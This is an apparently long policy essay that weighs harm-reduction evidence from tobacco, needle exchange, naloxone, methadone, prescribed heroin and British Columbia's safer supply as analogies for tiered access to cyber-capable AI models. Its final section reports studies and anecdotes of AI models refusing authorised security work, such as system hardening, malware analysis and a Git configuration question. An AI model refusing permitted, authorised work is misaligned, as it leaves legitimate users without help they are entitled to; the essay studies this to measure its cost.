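Between the 1950s and the end of the century, manufacturers put filters on nearly all American cigarettes, and the average tar yield fell by more than 60%. A machine measured that yield by drawing on each cigarette in a fixed way, but smokers took bigger or more frequent puffs and covered the ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, so they took in much of the tar and nicotine that the machine had missed. Some smoked more cigarettes a day, and some who might have quit switched to a "light" brand.

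The National Cancer Institute's *Low-Tar Cigarettes* reported a scientific review that found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Earlier reviews had concluded that lower-yield cigarettes probably reduced lung cancer somewhat among people who didn't smoke more of them. But according to the Institute of Medicine, light and filter cigarettes drew more people into smoking and raised the average smoker's daily consumption.

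Machine-measured tar was a surrogate outcome, an easy-to-count stand-in for the outcome that matters. It fell steadily, but the disease it stood for did not. In the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), the U.S. Congress found that low-tar and light cigarettes had not reduced risk across the population and might have increased it, and it wrote a standard to prevent another such failure.

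Under the U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products*, a company that wants to sell a "modified risk" product must now show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users and benefit the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. Because the standard is actual use, results from a smoking machine are not enough.

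For the second point, the FDA has to consider whether the product will attract people who would otherwise have quit tobacco or who have never used it. It must also compare the product with approved treatments such as nicotine gum, so being less harmful than cigarettes is not enough. The company carries the burden of proof and has to submit all its research, both favourable and unfavourable. The FDA then publishes the application, apart from trade secrets, and refers it to an outside scientific committee.

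Approval lasts for a limited period. The company must study how people use the product and report every year, and the FDA must withdraw the order if the findings no longer hold or if the company does not do the studies. For products too new for long-term disease studies, a weaker form of approval allows a company to advertise lower exposure to a harmful substance, but not lower risk of disease, for at most five years at a time.

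The standard is hard to meet in practice. The first entries in FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* date from October 2019, ten years after the law passed, and cover eight kinds of snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip. FDA has since added only four other product families.

The newest example is ZYN, a nicotine pouch. On 30 June 2026 the FDA (2026) allowed its maker, Swedish Match, to advertise that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six named diseases. The FDA issued this order under the full standard, although HCPLive (2026) pointed out that no long-term data on disease among ZYN users existed. The agency relied partly on chemical evidence that the pouches contain far less of the harmful substances found in cigarettes, and partly on studies of how consumers understood the claim. Even a strict standard can therefore allow inference when the outcome takes decades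 to appear.

To cover the gap, the FDA's letter to the company, *Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), requires studies at several points in time of who starts using ZYN, who switches completely from cigarettes, and who uses both. Someone who uses pouches at the office but still smokes at home may have gained little. (A penetration tester who gets access to Claude but still uses GLM-5.3 for half the work would be in a similar position.) The company also has to track use by people under 21, because several of its marketing methods are known to appeal to them.

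Critics think the FDA was too generous. Colliver (2026), in *FDA Clears Zyn*, reports that researchers fear the claim will help recruit a new generation of users, and that the pouches' popularity among young people had nearly quadrupled in the years after 2022. The FDA replied in effect that youth use was still low and that it could withdraw the order if this changed. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the FDA would notice a rise in youth use and act on it.

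Congress wrote into the 2009 Act that it sets no precedent for any other industry, so applying the standard to AI is only an analogy. The analogy is useful because tobacco companies, like AI companies, were judging the safety of products they sold.

### Evidence on needle and syringe programmes

Most of the evidence on needle exchange comes from observational studies, in which researchers follow people who inject drugs and compare those who use an exchange with those who don't. Aspinall and colleagues (2014), in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission among people who inject drugs*, pooled 12 such studies. HIV infections were 34% less frequent among people who had access to an exchange or used one regularly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 57% reduction to a 1% increase. In the six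 studies they rated as better, the reduction was 58%, with an interval from 19% to 78%.

The evidence is weaker for hepatitis C, which spreads more easily than HIV through shared equipment. The Cochrane review *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission in people who inject drugs* (Platt and colleagues, 2017) estimated that heavy use of a needle exchange cut new infections by 21%, but the confidence interval ran from a 61% reduction to a 61% increase. The European studies alone showed a 76% reduction. People who combined an exchange with a treatment such as methadone had 74% fewer infections, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Roll Call's statement that syringe services cut both HIV and hepatitis C by 50% is therefore much better supported for HIV.

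People who use needle exchanges differ from those who do not, and this difference can make a helpful programme look harmful. *High rates of HIV infection among injection drug users participating in needle exchange programs in Montreal* (Bruneau et al., 1997) reported a 33% cumulative probability of HIV infection among people who used exchanges and 13% among those who did not. Opponents of needle exchange used the result in the American debate. A likely explanation is that the exchanges attracted people who injected most often and were already at the greatest risk, a difference that statistical adjustment could only partly correct for.

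Tiered access has the opposite problem, because vetting selects organisations with accredited staff, managed devices and a security programme. These organisations would probably suffer fewer serious break-ins than others even without a better model, so a simple comparison between members and everyone else would make tiered access look more effective than it is.

In 1995, a National Research Council panel found no credible evidence that needle exchanges increased drug use among participants. Its evidence that exchanges did not create new injectors came from drug users' own accounts in interviews. In a 2001 review, the Institute of Medicine agreed that exchanges reduced harm among existing users but considered the evidence on new users weaker. People who start injecting because an exchange has made it seem safer may never appear in a study of the exchange's clients.

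More recently, *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction* (Packham, 2022) compared US counties where exchanges opened with counties where none did. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but deaths and hospital visits involving opioids rose. If both findings are right, a programme judged only by HIV diagnoses would look better than it was. However, the exchanges opened while fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, was spreading unevenly across the country, and places with a worsening drug problem may have been more likely to open one. Packham tried to account for these differences, but a comparison of counties can't completely rule out their influence.

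### Supervised injection sites

At a supervised injection site, people inject drugs they have brought with them while staff watch for overdoses. Insite, which opened in Vancouver in September 2003, was the first legal one in North America. Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in overdose mortality after the opening of North America's first medically supervised safer injecting facility*, compared overdose deaths before and after it opened, both near the site and in the rest of the city:

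| | Deaths per 100,000 person-years before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 500 metres of Insite | 253.8 | 165.1 | −35.0% |
| Rest of Vancouver | 7.6 | 6.9 | −9.3% |

The second row suggests what might have happened without Insite. If deaths near the site had fallen only as fast as in the rest of the city, the rate would have been about 230. The actual rate was 28% lower. This is much better evidence of the site's effect than the simple before-and-after fall of 35%, which includes the decline seen in the rest of the city.

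The Vancouver result is still fragile because it comes from one site, and the rates near it rest on 56 deaths before the opening and 33 after. The p-value for the local decline was 0.048, so a few more deaths afterwards would have pushed it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rest of Vancouver is also an odd comparison for a neighbourhood with more than thirty times its death rate. In a 2012 letter to *The Lancet*, Christian and colleagues argued that heavier policing in the area from April 2003 could have moved drug users and their deaths elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues disagreed, but with only one site, nobody can fully separate the effect of the policing from the effect of the opening.

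*Overdose mortality incidence and supervised consumption services in Toronto, Canada* (Rammohan and colleagues, 2024) covers nine sites that opened from 2017 onwards, when fentanyl had already reached the city. Overdose deaths within 500 metres of the sites fell by two-thirds, from 8.10 to 2.70 per 100,000 people, while neighbourhoods without a site saw no significant decline. The two studies agree despite covering different cities, decades and drugs, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, both studied places and did not follow individuals, so local death rates could have fallen partly because drug users moved away and died elsewhere in the city.

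Two overdose prevention centers opened in New York in November 2021. *First 2 Months of Operation at First Publicly Recognized Overdose Prevention Centers in US* (Harocopos et al., 2022) reports that 613 people made 5,975 visits and that staff intervened 125 times to reduce the risk of overdose. The study had no comparison group to show how many people would have died without these interventions. Some certainly would have, but many would have survived, although advocates often treat such interventions as lives saved.

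A later New York study, *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City* (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023), looked for harm to the neighbours, which many evaluations leave out. It compared the areas around the two sites with those around 17 needle exchanges that offered no supervised injection, and found no significant increase in violent or property crime. Arrests for drug possession fell by more than 80%, probably because the police chose to make fewer of them near the sites. A fall in any count that depends on enforcement, such as the number of accounts an AI company bans, can therefore mean either less of the activity or less effort to police it.

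### The HEALing Communities trial

Random assignment separates a programme's effects from existing differences between those who join and those who don't. The largest randomised trial in this field was the HEALing Communities Study, which the US government funded with more than $340 million. Researchers randomly assigned 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio either to receive help at once or to wait. Local coalitions in the first group chose from measures that earlier research had supported, including giving out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, expanding treatment with methadone or buprenorphine, and making opioid prescribing safer. The aim was to cut opioid overdose deaths by 40%.

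*Community-Based Cluster-Randomized Trial to Reduce Opioid Overdose Deaths* (HEALing Communities Study Consortium, 2024) compared death rates from July 2021 to June 2022. The rate was 47.2 per 100,000 adults in the communities that received help and 51.7 in those that waited. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower in the communities that received help, with a 95% confidence interval from a 24% reduction to a 9% increase. The trial therefore did not show whether the programme saved lives, but its results make an average reduction close to 40% in that year very unlikely.

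Delay was part of the reason. The communities eventually put 615 measures into practice, but only 38% had started when the comparison year began. The pandemic had disrupted the work, and the drug supply was becoming more dangerous. Supporters of harm reduction can fairly say that the trial tested a late and partial version of the programme, though real programmes are often late and partial too.

The trial undermines the assumption that a community will see a visible fall in deaths once it adopts several measures that each have good evidence behind them. It also tested a package, so its results can't show whether naloxone or needle exchange works on its own.

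### Whether naloxone access laws increased drug use

Naloxone provides the best-known test of whether protecting people leads them to take more risks. It can restore breathing within minutes after an opioid overdose, and it has almost no effect on somebody who hasn't taken opioids. Between 2010 and 2015 most American states passed laws making it easier to get, for example by letting doctors prescribe it to a drug user's family or pharmacists hand it out without an individual prescription.

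The economists Doleac and Mukherjee argued in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022) that these laws might have backfired. Because states passed the laws at different dates, they could compare places with and without one. In urban areas, the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, and did not measurably reduce deaths on average. A 2018 draft had reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest and drew an angry response from public health researchers.

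Other economists had used a similar method and reached a more favourable result. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Rees and colleagues (2019) found that the laws reduced opioid-related deaths by 9% to 11%, and saw no sign that recreational use of prescription painkillers had increased.

Rees and colleagues studied 1999 to 2014, while Doleac and Mukherjee studied 2010 to 2015, when fentanyl was arriving in the Midwest and the Northeast. Frank, Humphreys and Pollack objected in *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018) that if fentanyl reached a state at about the time its naloxone law took effect, deaths would rise afterwards, but not because of the law. Doleac and Mukherjee controlled for regional trends, but there was no good measure of how much fentanyl was on the street in each place.

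Researchers also disagreed over what to count as a naloxone access law. Many of the laws changed little at first because few pharmacies stocked the drug. *Association Between State Laws Facilitating Pharmacy Distribution of Naloxone and Risk of Fatal Overdose* (Abouk, Pacula and Powell, 2019) separated laws that gave pharmacists direct authority to supply naloxone from weaker ones. Under the stronger laws, fatal overdoses fell by 27% in the second year and 34% in later years. The weaker laws had little effect, so a study that averages over both kinds can easily miss the effect of the stronger ones.

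Emergency visits are ambiguous as well, because somebody who would have died at home may now survive and go to hospital. Abouk and colleagues found that visits for nonfatal overdoses rose by 15% even as deaths fell. Doleac and Mukherjee themselves named two ways drug use could increase. People may take more risks because naloxone is at hand, and people who would have died may survive to use drugs again. Only the first is a case of protection leading to more risk-taking, since the second results from preventing deaths, which is the aim of a harm reduction programme.

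*Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution in Massachusetts* (Walley and colleagues, 2013) studied naloxone itself, instead of laws about it, and its results support the critics. The study followed 19 communities as programmes trained drug users and their friends. Compared with years without training, overdose death rates were 27% lower when a community had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents and 46% lower when it had trained more. Death rates were lower where more people had been trained, as one would expect if naloxone was the cause, though the communities weren't randomly chosen.

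The evidence that naloxone saves lives is stronger than the evidence that it encourages drug use, but Doleac and Mukherjee were right to test whether it does both. Their worry was plausible because faster driving had offset part of the gain from safer cars, and changes in how people smoked had offset all of the gain from low-tar cigarettes.

### A working standard

These cases suggest five things that a company should be able to show before it calls a tiered access programme harm reduction:

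1. It has defined the outcome in advance. The company names the harm it expects to reduce, who suffers it and over what period. If it has to use a surrogate, as the FDA did for ZYN, it explains why the surrogate should track the harm and keeps checking that it does.
2. It has a comparison group. The members' results need to be set against those of similar people without access. Where more applicants qualify than the company can admit at once, it could draw lots for the order of admission, as the HEALing researchers did with communities.
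3. It counts harm to outsiders. In New York the outsiders were neighbours of the injection sites. For a hacking model they include the members' clients and anyone whose systems a leaked exploit could reach.
4. It tests for increased use. The company looks for members taking more risks because they trust the safeguards, and it checks whether the programme has drawn new people into attack work.
5. It keeps monitoring after launch, and an unfavourable result can end the programme. The tobacco law has such a rule, with an outside agency to enforce it.

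None of the programmes in this section met all five conditions when it began, and several of the best known met none. The first needle exchange opened in Amsterdam in 1983, before there could be evidence that it prevented HIV. Insite had been open for nearly eight years when Marshall and colleagues published their study of deaths.

Advocates had good reasons not to wait for evidence. Each month of delay meant more HIV infections, which were then usually fatal. Lurie and Drucker (1997), in *An opportunity lost*, estimated that the United States could have prevented between 4,394 and 9,666 HIV infections from 1987 to 1995 by adopting needle exchange nationally. The range depends on how effective one assumes exchanges to be. When the government kept its funding ban in 1998, Public Citizen, the advocacy group where Lurie worked, pointed out that seven federally funded reports since 1991 had already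 found that exchanges met both of the law's conditions. By then the demand for more proof looked to advocates like a way of never acting. They could also argue that exchanges had to open before anyone could study them.

The Institute of Medicine drew nearly the opposite lesson, suggesting that harm reduction measures may need a higher standard of proof than other policies because a failed one can do widespread and lasting damage. It also suggested that governments may need to take one step at a time and watch the results closely. It noted that methadone might have turned out to create new heroin users, which would have been hard to reverse.

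Both positions weigh the damage from waiting against the damage from a mistake. Delaying needle exchange did large and well-documented damage, and a city could close an exchange that went wrong. An AI company can also close an account, but it can't recall an exploit that a member has already copied. To justify starting before the evidence is in, the company would need to show that refusing applicants does roughly as much damage as delaying needle exchange did.

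## Precedents for relaxing rules for trusted people

Three drug programmes resemble tiered access more closely than needle exchange does, because they gave selected people a dangerous drug under looser rules. American methadone clinics let patients take home weeks of doses at a time, clinics in Europe and Canada gave heroin to people whom methadone had failed, and doctors in British Columbia prescribed opioid tablets to people at risk of dying from street drugs. All three had to deal with leakage, which drug policy calls diversion, because a patient might sell the drug or give it away. (Governments also license laboratories to work with dangerous pathogens, a precedent that matters mainly for catastrophic misuse.)

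### Take-home methadone

Since 1972 the United States has let only certified clinics dispense methadone for addiction. Before the pandemic, most patients had to come in five or six mornings a week and take the dose in front of staff. In March 2020 the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration relaxed this rule to limit the spread of COVID-19. If their state agreed, clinics could send stable patients home with up to 28 days' supply and less stable ones with up to 14.

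Clinic staff decided who was stable, and they had been watching many of these patients take their doses almost every day. AI companies rarely know an applicant that well, since credentials and attestations are weak evidence of how a team will behave once it has the model.

A few states refused the change, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality* (Harris, 2024) compared overdose deaths involving methadone in 41 states and Washington, D.C., which allowed the longer supplies, with those in Hawaii, Montana and Wisconsin, which didn't. In April 2020, monthly deaths rose by 50.8% in the first group and 50.6% in the second. In a simple before-and-after study, the new rule would have appeared to cause about 98 extra deaths a month. Since deaths rose about as sharply where the old rule still applied, the pandemic is a better explanation.

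The match is less impressive than it looks, because the jump in the three refusing states was fewer than three deaths a month. Harris also reports that deaths then fell by 2.31 a month where clinics could give longer supplies and by only 0.12 in the refusing states, but the first group had far more deaths to begin with. Relative to the level just after the jump, deaths fell by about 0.8% a month in the first group and 1.5% in the second. The same difference in size inflates the study's estimate of 53 additional deaths a month in the states that relaxed the rule, deaths that Harris attributes mainly to the pandemic. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that longer supplies either prevented deaths or caused them.

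Roy, Buonora and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality*, examined what happened after Ohio (March 2021), Indiana (July 2021) and Florida (May 2022) tightened their rules again. If take-home doses had been killing people, methadone deaths should have fallen in these states compared with the 16 that kept the longer supplies. The researchers detected no such fall. After adjusting for other overdose deaths, they estimated a change of −0.01 deaths per 100,000 people a quarter (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.11). Harris's counts imply a typical rate of roughly 0.3, so the study could have missed a change of a third. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have been too small to detect modest increases.

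An overall average can also hide local differences. *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* found that after the change, deaths fell in the centres of large metropolitan areas but rose in rural counties around small towns.

Deaths are an indirect measure of leakage, because a death certificate doesn't show whether the methadone came from a clinic, a pain prescription or a dealer. Harris cites research suggesting that patients given longer supplies of methadone diverted little of it, and says people who share it often do so to help a friend or relative through withdrawal. Methadone produces little of the high that drug buyers want, which limits the effect of diverted doses on the illegal market. A working exploit may be worth much more to an outsider, so low leakage of methadone is weak evidence that a tiered-access AI programme would leak little.

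In February 2024 the federal agency made the longer supplies permanent, though states and clinics can still decline to offer them. Arizona, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi and Ohio have each withdrawn permission at some point, and Ohio restored it after about a year.

### Prescribed heroin

Switzerland began offering injectable heroin in 1994 to people whom standard treatment hadn't helped, as *New Approaches in Drug Dependence* describes. Patients injected under supervision in clinics. Their health improved, and they used fewer illegal drugs and committed fewer crimes. However, they also received psychological and social support. *NAOMI*, an account of a later Canadian trial, explains that a World Health Organization panel could not tell in 1999 whether the heroin or the support had made the difference. OpenAI's first security pilot would be similarly hard to evaluate because it combined more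 permissive models with credits for defenders.

In two randomised trials, Dutch researchers gave some patients heroin plus methadone for 12 months and others methadone alone. According to *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, 55.5% of patients given injectable heroin improved enough to count as responders, compared with 31.2% on methadone alone. In the trial of inhaled heroin, the figures were 49.7% and 26.9%. Serious adverse events were about equally common in both groups.

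In a German trial with 1,032 patients in seven cities, the heroin and methadone groups received the same kind of support, which addressed the panel's objection. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* reports that 67% of the heroin patients were still in treatment after a year.

The Canadian trial, also called NAOMI, ran in Vancouver and Montreal from 2005 to 2008. *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition from injection to oral* lists the entry conditions. Applicants had to be at least 25, inject opioids every day, have used them for at least five years and have tried at least two treatments, including methadone. These conditions selected people for need. Patients injected heroin at the clinic, so nobody had to trust them with it. A small third group received hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, without knowing which of the two drugs they were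 getting. The results below come from Boston University's *Heroin to Treat Opioid Dependence* (2009) and MDedge, a medical news site.

| | Heroin | Methadone | Hydromorphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 115 | 111 | 25 |
| Retention in treatment | 88% | 54% | 88% |
| Cut illegal drug use or other illegal activity by at least 20% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Serious adverse events | 51 | 18 | 10 |

Before the trial, patients in both main groups used street heroin on about 27 days a month. By the end, patients given heroin in the trial used street heroin on 5 days a month, and those given methadone used it on 12.

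Prescribed heroin was also more dangerous than methadone in some respects. Boston University reports 11 overdoses and 7 seizures among the heroin patients and none among the methadone patients. That count is evidently incomplete, because the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that one methadone patient died of an opioid overdose during the trial. The trial's investigators concluded that clinics should provide heroin only where staff can intervene quickly. Supervision therefore protects patients from overdose as well as keeping the drug from outsiders.

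In *Heroin on trial* (2015), Strang and colleagues reviewed six randomised trials and found that supervised heroin reduced street heroin use more than the alternatives did. In its summary of the review, the European drugs agency agrees that the treatment works but asks for more attention to safety. According to *‘This is hardcore’*, a study of an English clinic, several countries had by then made the treatment standard practice, including Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark.

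### What made the evidence persuasive

The methadone and heroin programmes come closer than most to meeting the five-part working standard. Researchers could measure outcomes within months, using deaths for the methadone programme and days of street heroin use for the heroin programme. Clinics knew who their patients were and how much of the drug each had received. Both programmes also had comparison groups, because some states refused the methadone change and the heroin researchers assigned patients at random.

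The authorities could also tighten the rules. This made a mistake less harmful, and for methadone it produced new evidence, because Roy and colleagues could study the states that had tightened theirs. AI companies can also tighten access, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its Blue tier between August and December. A company that tightened access for some members before others could compare the two groups.

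However, tightening a rule can hurt people who relied on the looser one. When the Dutch trials ended and patients had to give up prescribed heroin, 82% of those who had responded to it deteriorated rapidly. Losing access to a model would harm a security team far less, but the team may have dropped other tools while it had access. A company that may want to tighten access later should tell members so at the start.

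The heroin trials measured effects on patients much better than effects on outsiders. This gap was acceptable because a patient who injects a dose at the clinic has nothing left to sell, but a member of an AI programme can keep an exploit.

### British Columbia's safer supply

British Columbia relaxed its prescribing rules in the same month that the United States relaxed its rules for methadone clinics. Fentanyl had made street drugs much deadlier, and the province wanted to give people who used them an alternative of known strength. Doctors and nurse practitioners could prescribe up to 14 hydromorphone tablets a day, at no charge to the patient. The province first called this "risk mitigation", then "prescribed safer supply", and now calls it "prescribed alternatives".

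Safer supply had loose entry conditions. People could qualify if they had declined addiction treatment, or if they used illegal opioids without meeting the criteria for a disorder. Prescribers decided whether anyone had to watch them take the tablets. Take-home methadone patients already belonged to a certified programme and heroin patients injected in front of staff, but safer supply required neither safeguard.

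Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality*, matched 5,356 people who had received the opioids with 5,356 similar people who had not, and followed both groups week by week until August 2021. There were 24 deaths following weeks in which people received the opioids (0.27 per 1,000 person-weeks) and 207 following weeks in which they didn't (0.67 per 1,000 person-weeks). After adjustment, the risk of death in the following week was 61% lower for people who had received at least one day's supply and 91% lower for people who had received four days' or more.

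The 91% figure is too large for safer drugs alone to explain. Overdoses caused about two-thirds of the deaths in the weeks without safer supply, so preventing every overdose would have cut deaths by only that much. Slaunwhite and colleagues suggest that the medical care that came with the prescriptions may also have helped. Another possibility is that some people stopped collecting prescriptions because their health or circumstances were already deteriorating. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but health records don't capture all of them. The result was also less certain among people who had not recently had a treatment such as methadone, for whom the confidence interval included no effect.

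Even so, recipients probably do benefit. Deaths were lower among those who received more, and street fentanyl is dangerous enough that replacing some of it should help.

Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2024), in *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes*, instead studied the whole population, comparing the province with Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which had no such policy. They found that hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 63%. Their follow-up, *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (2025), compared British Columbia with six provinces over a longer period and estimated the rise at 33%, or about 93 extra admissions a quarter. The increase reached 58% after the province also decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs in 2023. Neither study found a clear change in deaths.

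Other things may explain part of the rise. Admissions went from 5.03 per 100,000 people in the last quarter of 2019 to 8.73 in the third quarter of 2020, when the programme was only about six months old. That is fast for an effect that depends on patients selling tablets and new users buying them. The pandemic had also disrupted services, and street drugs may have become more toxic in British Columbia than elsewhere. But the 2024 study found a slightly larger increase after excluding the first year of the pandemic.

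### Benefits to participants and effects on everyone else

Both sets of results can be right, even though they seem to conflict. If safer supply cut recipients' risk of death by 61%, about 62 recipients would have died without it, instead of 24. The programme would have prevented roughly 38 deaths in 17 months, or about 0.1 per 100,000 residents a quarter. That benefit would have been too small for the 2025 study to detect, because its confidence interval for deaths ran from a decrease of about 3 per 100,000 to an increase of about 5.

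Both kinds of study would also have missed a harm large enough to cancel the whole benefit, such as seven additional deaths a quarter from diverted tablets. Slaunwhite and colleagues could not measure diversion because pharmacy records show who collected a drug, not who took it.

This problem is central to *White Paper Providing an Economic Framework for Thinking Through Possible Effects* (2024), a report the economist Jonathan Caulkins wrote for the province's health officer. He argues that studies of participants alone can never show whether such a programme is good for society. He compares such programmes to antibiotics, whose overuse mainly harms people other than the patient by breeding resistant bacteria. Keith Humphreys, one of the critics of the naloxone study, similarly complained to Canadian members of parliament that researchers had studied people enrolled in the programmes but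 not the effects of diversion on the community, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

Patients had a strong incentive to sell their tablets. Caulkins estimates that 14 tablets a day could at first have brought in about $70, or more than $25,000 a year. The tablets were also too weak for many patients, who could trade them for something stronger. A typical recipient got the equivalent of 347 milligrams of morphine a day, while Caulkins estimates that a common daily amount of street fentanyl is equivalent to about 2,400. Drug Policy Facts' *Diversion in Safer Opioid Supply Programs* quotes interviews with 25 clients of a Toronto programme, some of whom gave medication to others to relieve their withdrawal.

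The harm from diversion depends on who ends up with the tablets. Diversion may prevent overdoses if they go to people who would otherwise take street fentanyl, but it may create new addictions, which can take years to appear, if they go to teenagers who have never used opioids. Caulkins therefore declined to predict whether the policy would succeed.

Tracing the tablets was difficult. Safer supply prescriptions had no separate code at first, so researchers had to infer which prescriptions belonged to the programme. According to the Government of British Columbia (2025), 97% of people prescribed an opioid in December 2024 received it for reasons other than safer supply, such as pain. A hydromorphone tablet sold on the street might therefore have come from a patient outside the programme. The price of an 8-milligram tablet in Vancouver had fallen to $2 or less, which suggests plentiful supply,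 but Caulkins could not establish that safer supply had caused the fall.

By February 2025 the province considered the evidence of diversion strong enough to act. iNFOnews' *B.C. ending take-home safer supply of opioids to stop criminal diversion* (2025) reported that patients would now have to take their doses in front of a health professional. The ministry had also received allegations against more than 60 pharmacies, in an investigation into suspected abuses such as offering patients incentives to collect dispensing fees. The programme therefore had a problem besides diversion, because some of the people with a motive to abuse it worked for the pharmacies that were supposed to control access.

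The supervision rule took effect immediately for new patients, and the province required everyone else to switch to supervised doses by 30 December 2025. The B.C. Ministry of Health's *Access to Prescribed Alternatives in British Columbia* (2025) allows some exceptions. Clinically stable patients may take some doses home if they live far from a pharmacy or have to be at work or school, provided they have regular urine tests. Methadone patients similarly receive unsupervised doses after showing they can handle them. Caulkins had suggested starting with supervised doses and expanding later, but British Columbia began with take-home tablets and added supervision five years afterwards.

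CTV News reported that advocates for drug users condemned the change. Their concern has some basis, because people who can't visit a pharmacy several times a day may go back to street drugs. The number of people receiving hydromorphone through the programme fell from more than 4,500 in March 2023 to about 2,200 in July 2025, according to a December release from the Government of British Columbia. The new rule can't have caused the whole decline, since the peak came almost two years before the announcement. The figures also don't show how many of those who left had been selling their tablets and how many had been relying on them.

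The ministry's policy sets five performance measures: the number of clients, new clients, doses and prescribers, and the share of doses taken under supervision. None of them measures deaths or how many tablets reach people outside the program. The province says it monitors fatal overdoses and new cases of opioid addiction separately, and those figures will be more useful for judging the change.

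## Measuring what refusals cost legitimate users

In British Columbia, people who couldn't get a safer opioid often used street fentanyl, so the harm of turning them away was obvious. The effect of an AI model's refusal on a penetration tester, a doctor or a biologist is much less obvious. Some rephrase the request and lose a minute. If nearly all of them do, refusals cause little harm, and a programme that reduces refusals can't prevent much.

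### How to count the cost

A company or an outside researcher could measure the cost in five steps:

1. Collect real tasks that somebody had authorised, such as a month of work from several testing firms.
2. Count how often the model blocked them. Outright refusals, answers from a weaker fallback model, answers that broke off halfway and answers too vague to use each need a separate count.
3. Check each block against the developer's own policy.
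4. Record how long the block delayed the work, and whether the person gave up.
5. Record which tool the person turned to next.

Measuring refusals on real tasks matters because results from invented test questions vary so much. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused far more harmless questions on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another standard test. But three small open-weight models refused none of XSTest's harmless questions when *ORFuzz* (2025) tested them. A testing firm couldn't use either result to estimate how many blocks to expect in a working week.

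Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request that the developer's own policy would allow. Many refusals that hinder legitimate users don't fit that definition. For example, a public Claude model that refuses to write an exploit for an authorised penetration tester is working as intended, even though the tester loses the help. Evaluators should count both kinds of refusal because they have different remedies. A better classifier can remove mistaken refusals for everyone, while deliberate refusals of legitimate work call for tiered access.

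In practice the two kinds overlap. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are "likely benign", as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating borderline requests on five properties: how much the request would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how much the request would help defenders, how often legitimate users make it, and how technically complex it is. The framework started from the observation that three frontier models refused a request and then complied when only the preamble changed. Evaluators should disagree less often when they rate a request's content than when they guess at the user's intentions.

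### Refusals in security work

The best evidence on defenders comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, although all were legitimate because the organisers had authorised the work.

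The models refused most often when students asked for help with system hardening (43.8% of requests), which means closing off ways into a computer. They refused 34.3% of requests for help with malware analysis, 22.7% with vulnerability assessment and 18.9% with incident response. They never refused to help with reading logs.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But those words can't explain most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate implies that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so roughly seven in eight refused requests contained none. Campbell and colleagues also found that the listed words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. The models seem to react to a request's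 general resemblance to harmful ones.

Saying that the work was authorised made a refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned it mainly when they wanted something sensitive, but when the researchers reworded requests to leave it out, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second try. The result still supports vetting, because stating their authorisation didn't help the students.

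The 12.2% figure is probably out of date because the models were from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which refused 19.5% of requests), GPT-4o (10.2%) and the open-weight Llama 3.3 (6.6%). The count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. The data consist of single exchanges, so they can't show whether a student rephrased the request, gave up or opened another tool.

More recent evidence is anecdotal. After Anthropic added real-time cyber classifiers to its Opus 4.7 model in April 2026, professionals complained. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The error message suggested switching to an older Claude model. Anthropic approved Helton for its verification programme a few days later.

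The newsletter AppSec Santa describes how Claude Code refused to help the newsletter's author analyse a worm that looked for developers' login tokens, including those for Claude Code itself. The author applied for access at noon, was approved by 3:27 that afternoon, and then got a full answer to essentially the same question. The refusal delayed the work by a few hours, and the author still thought it was the right call.

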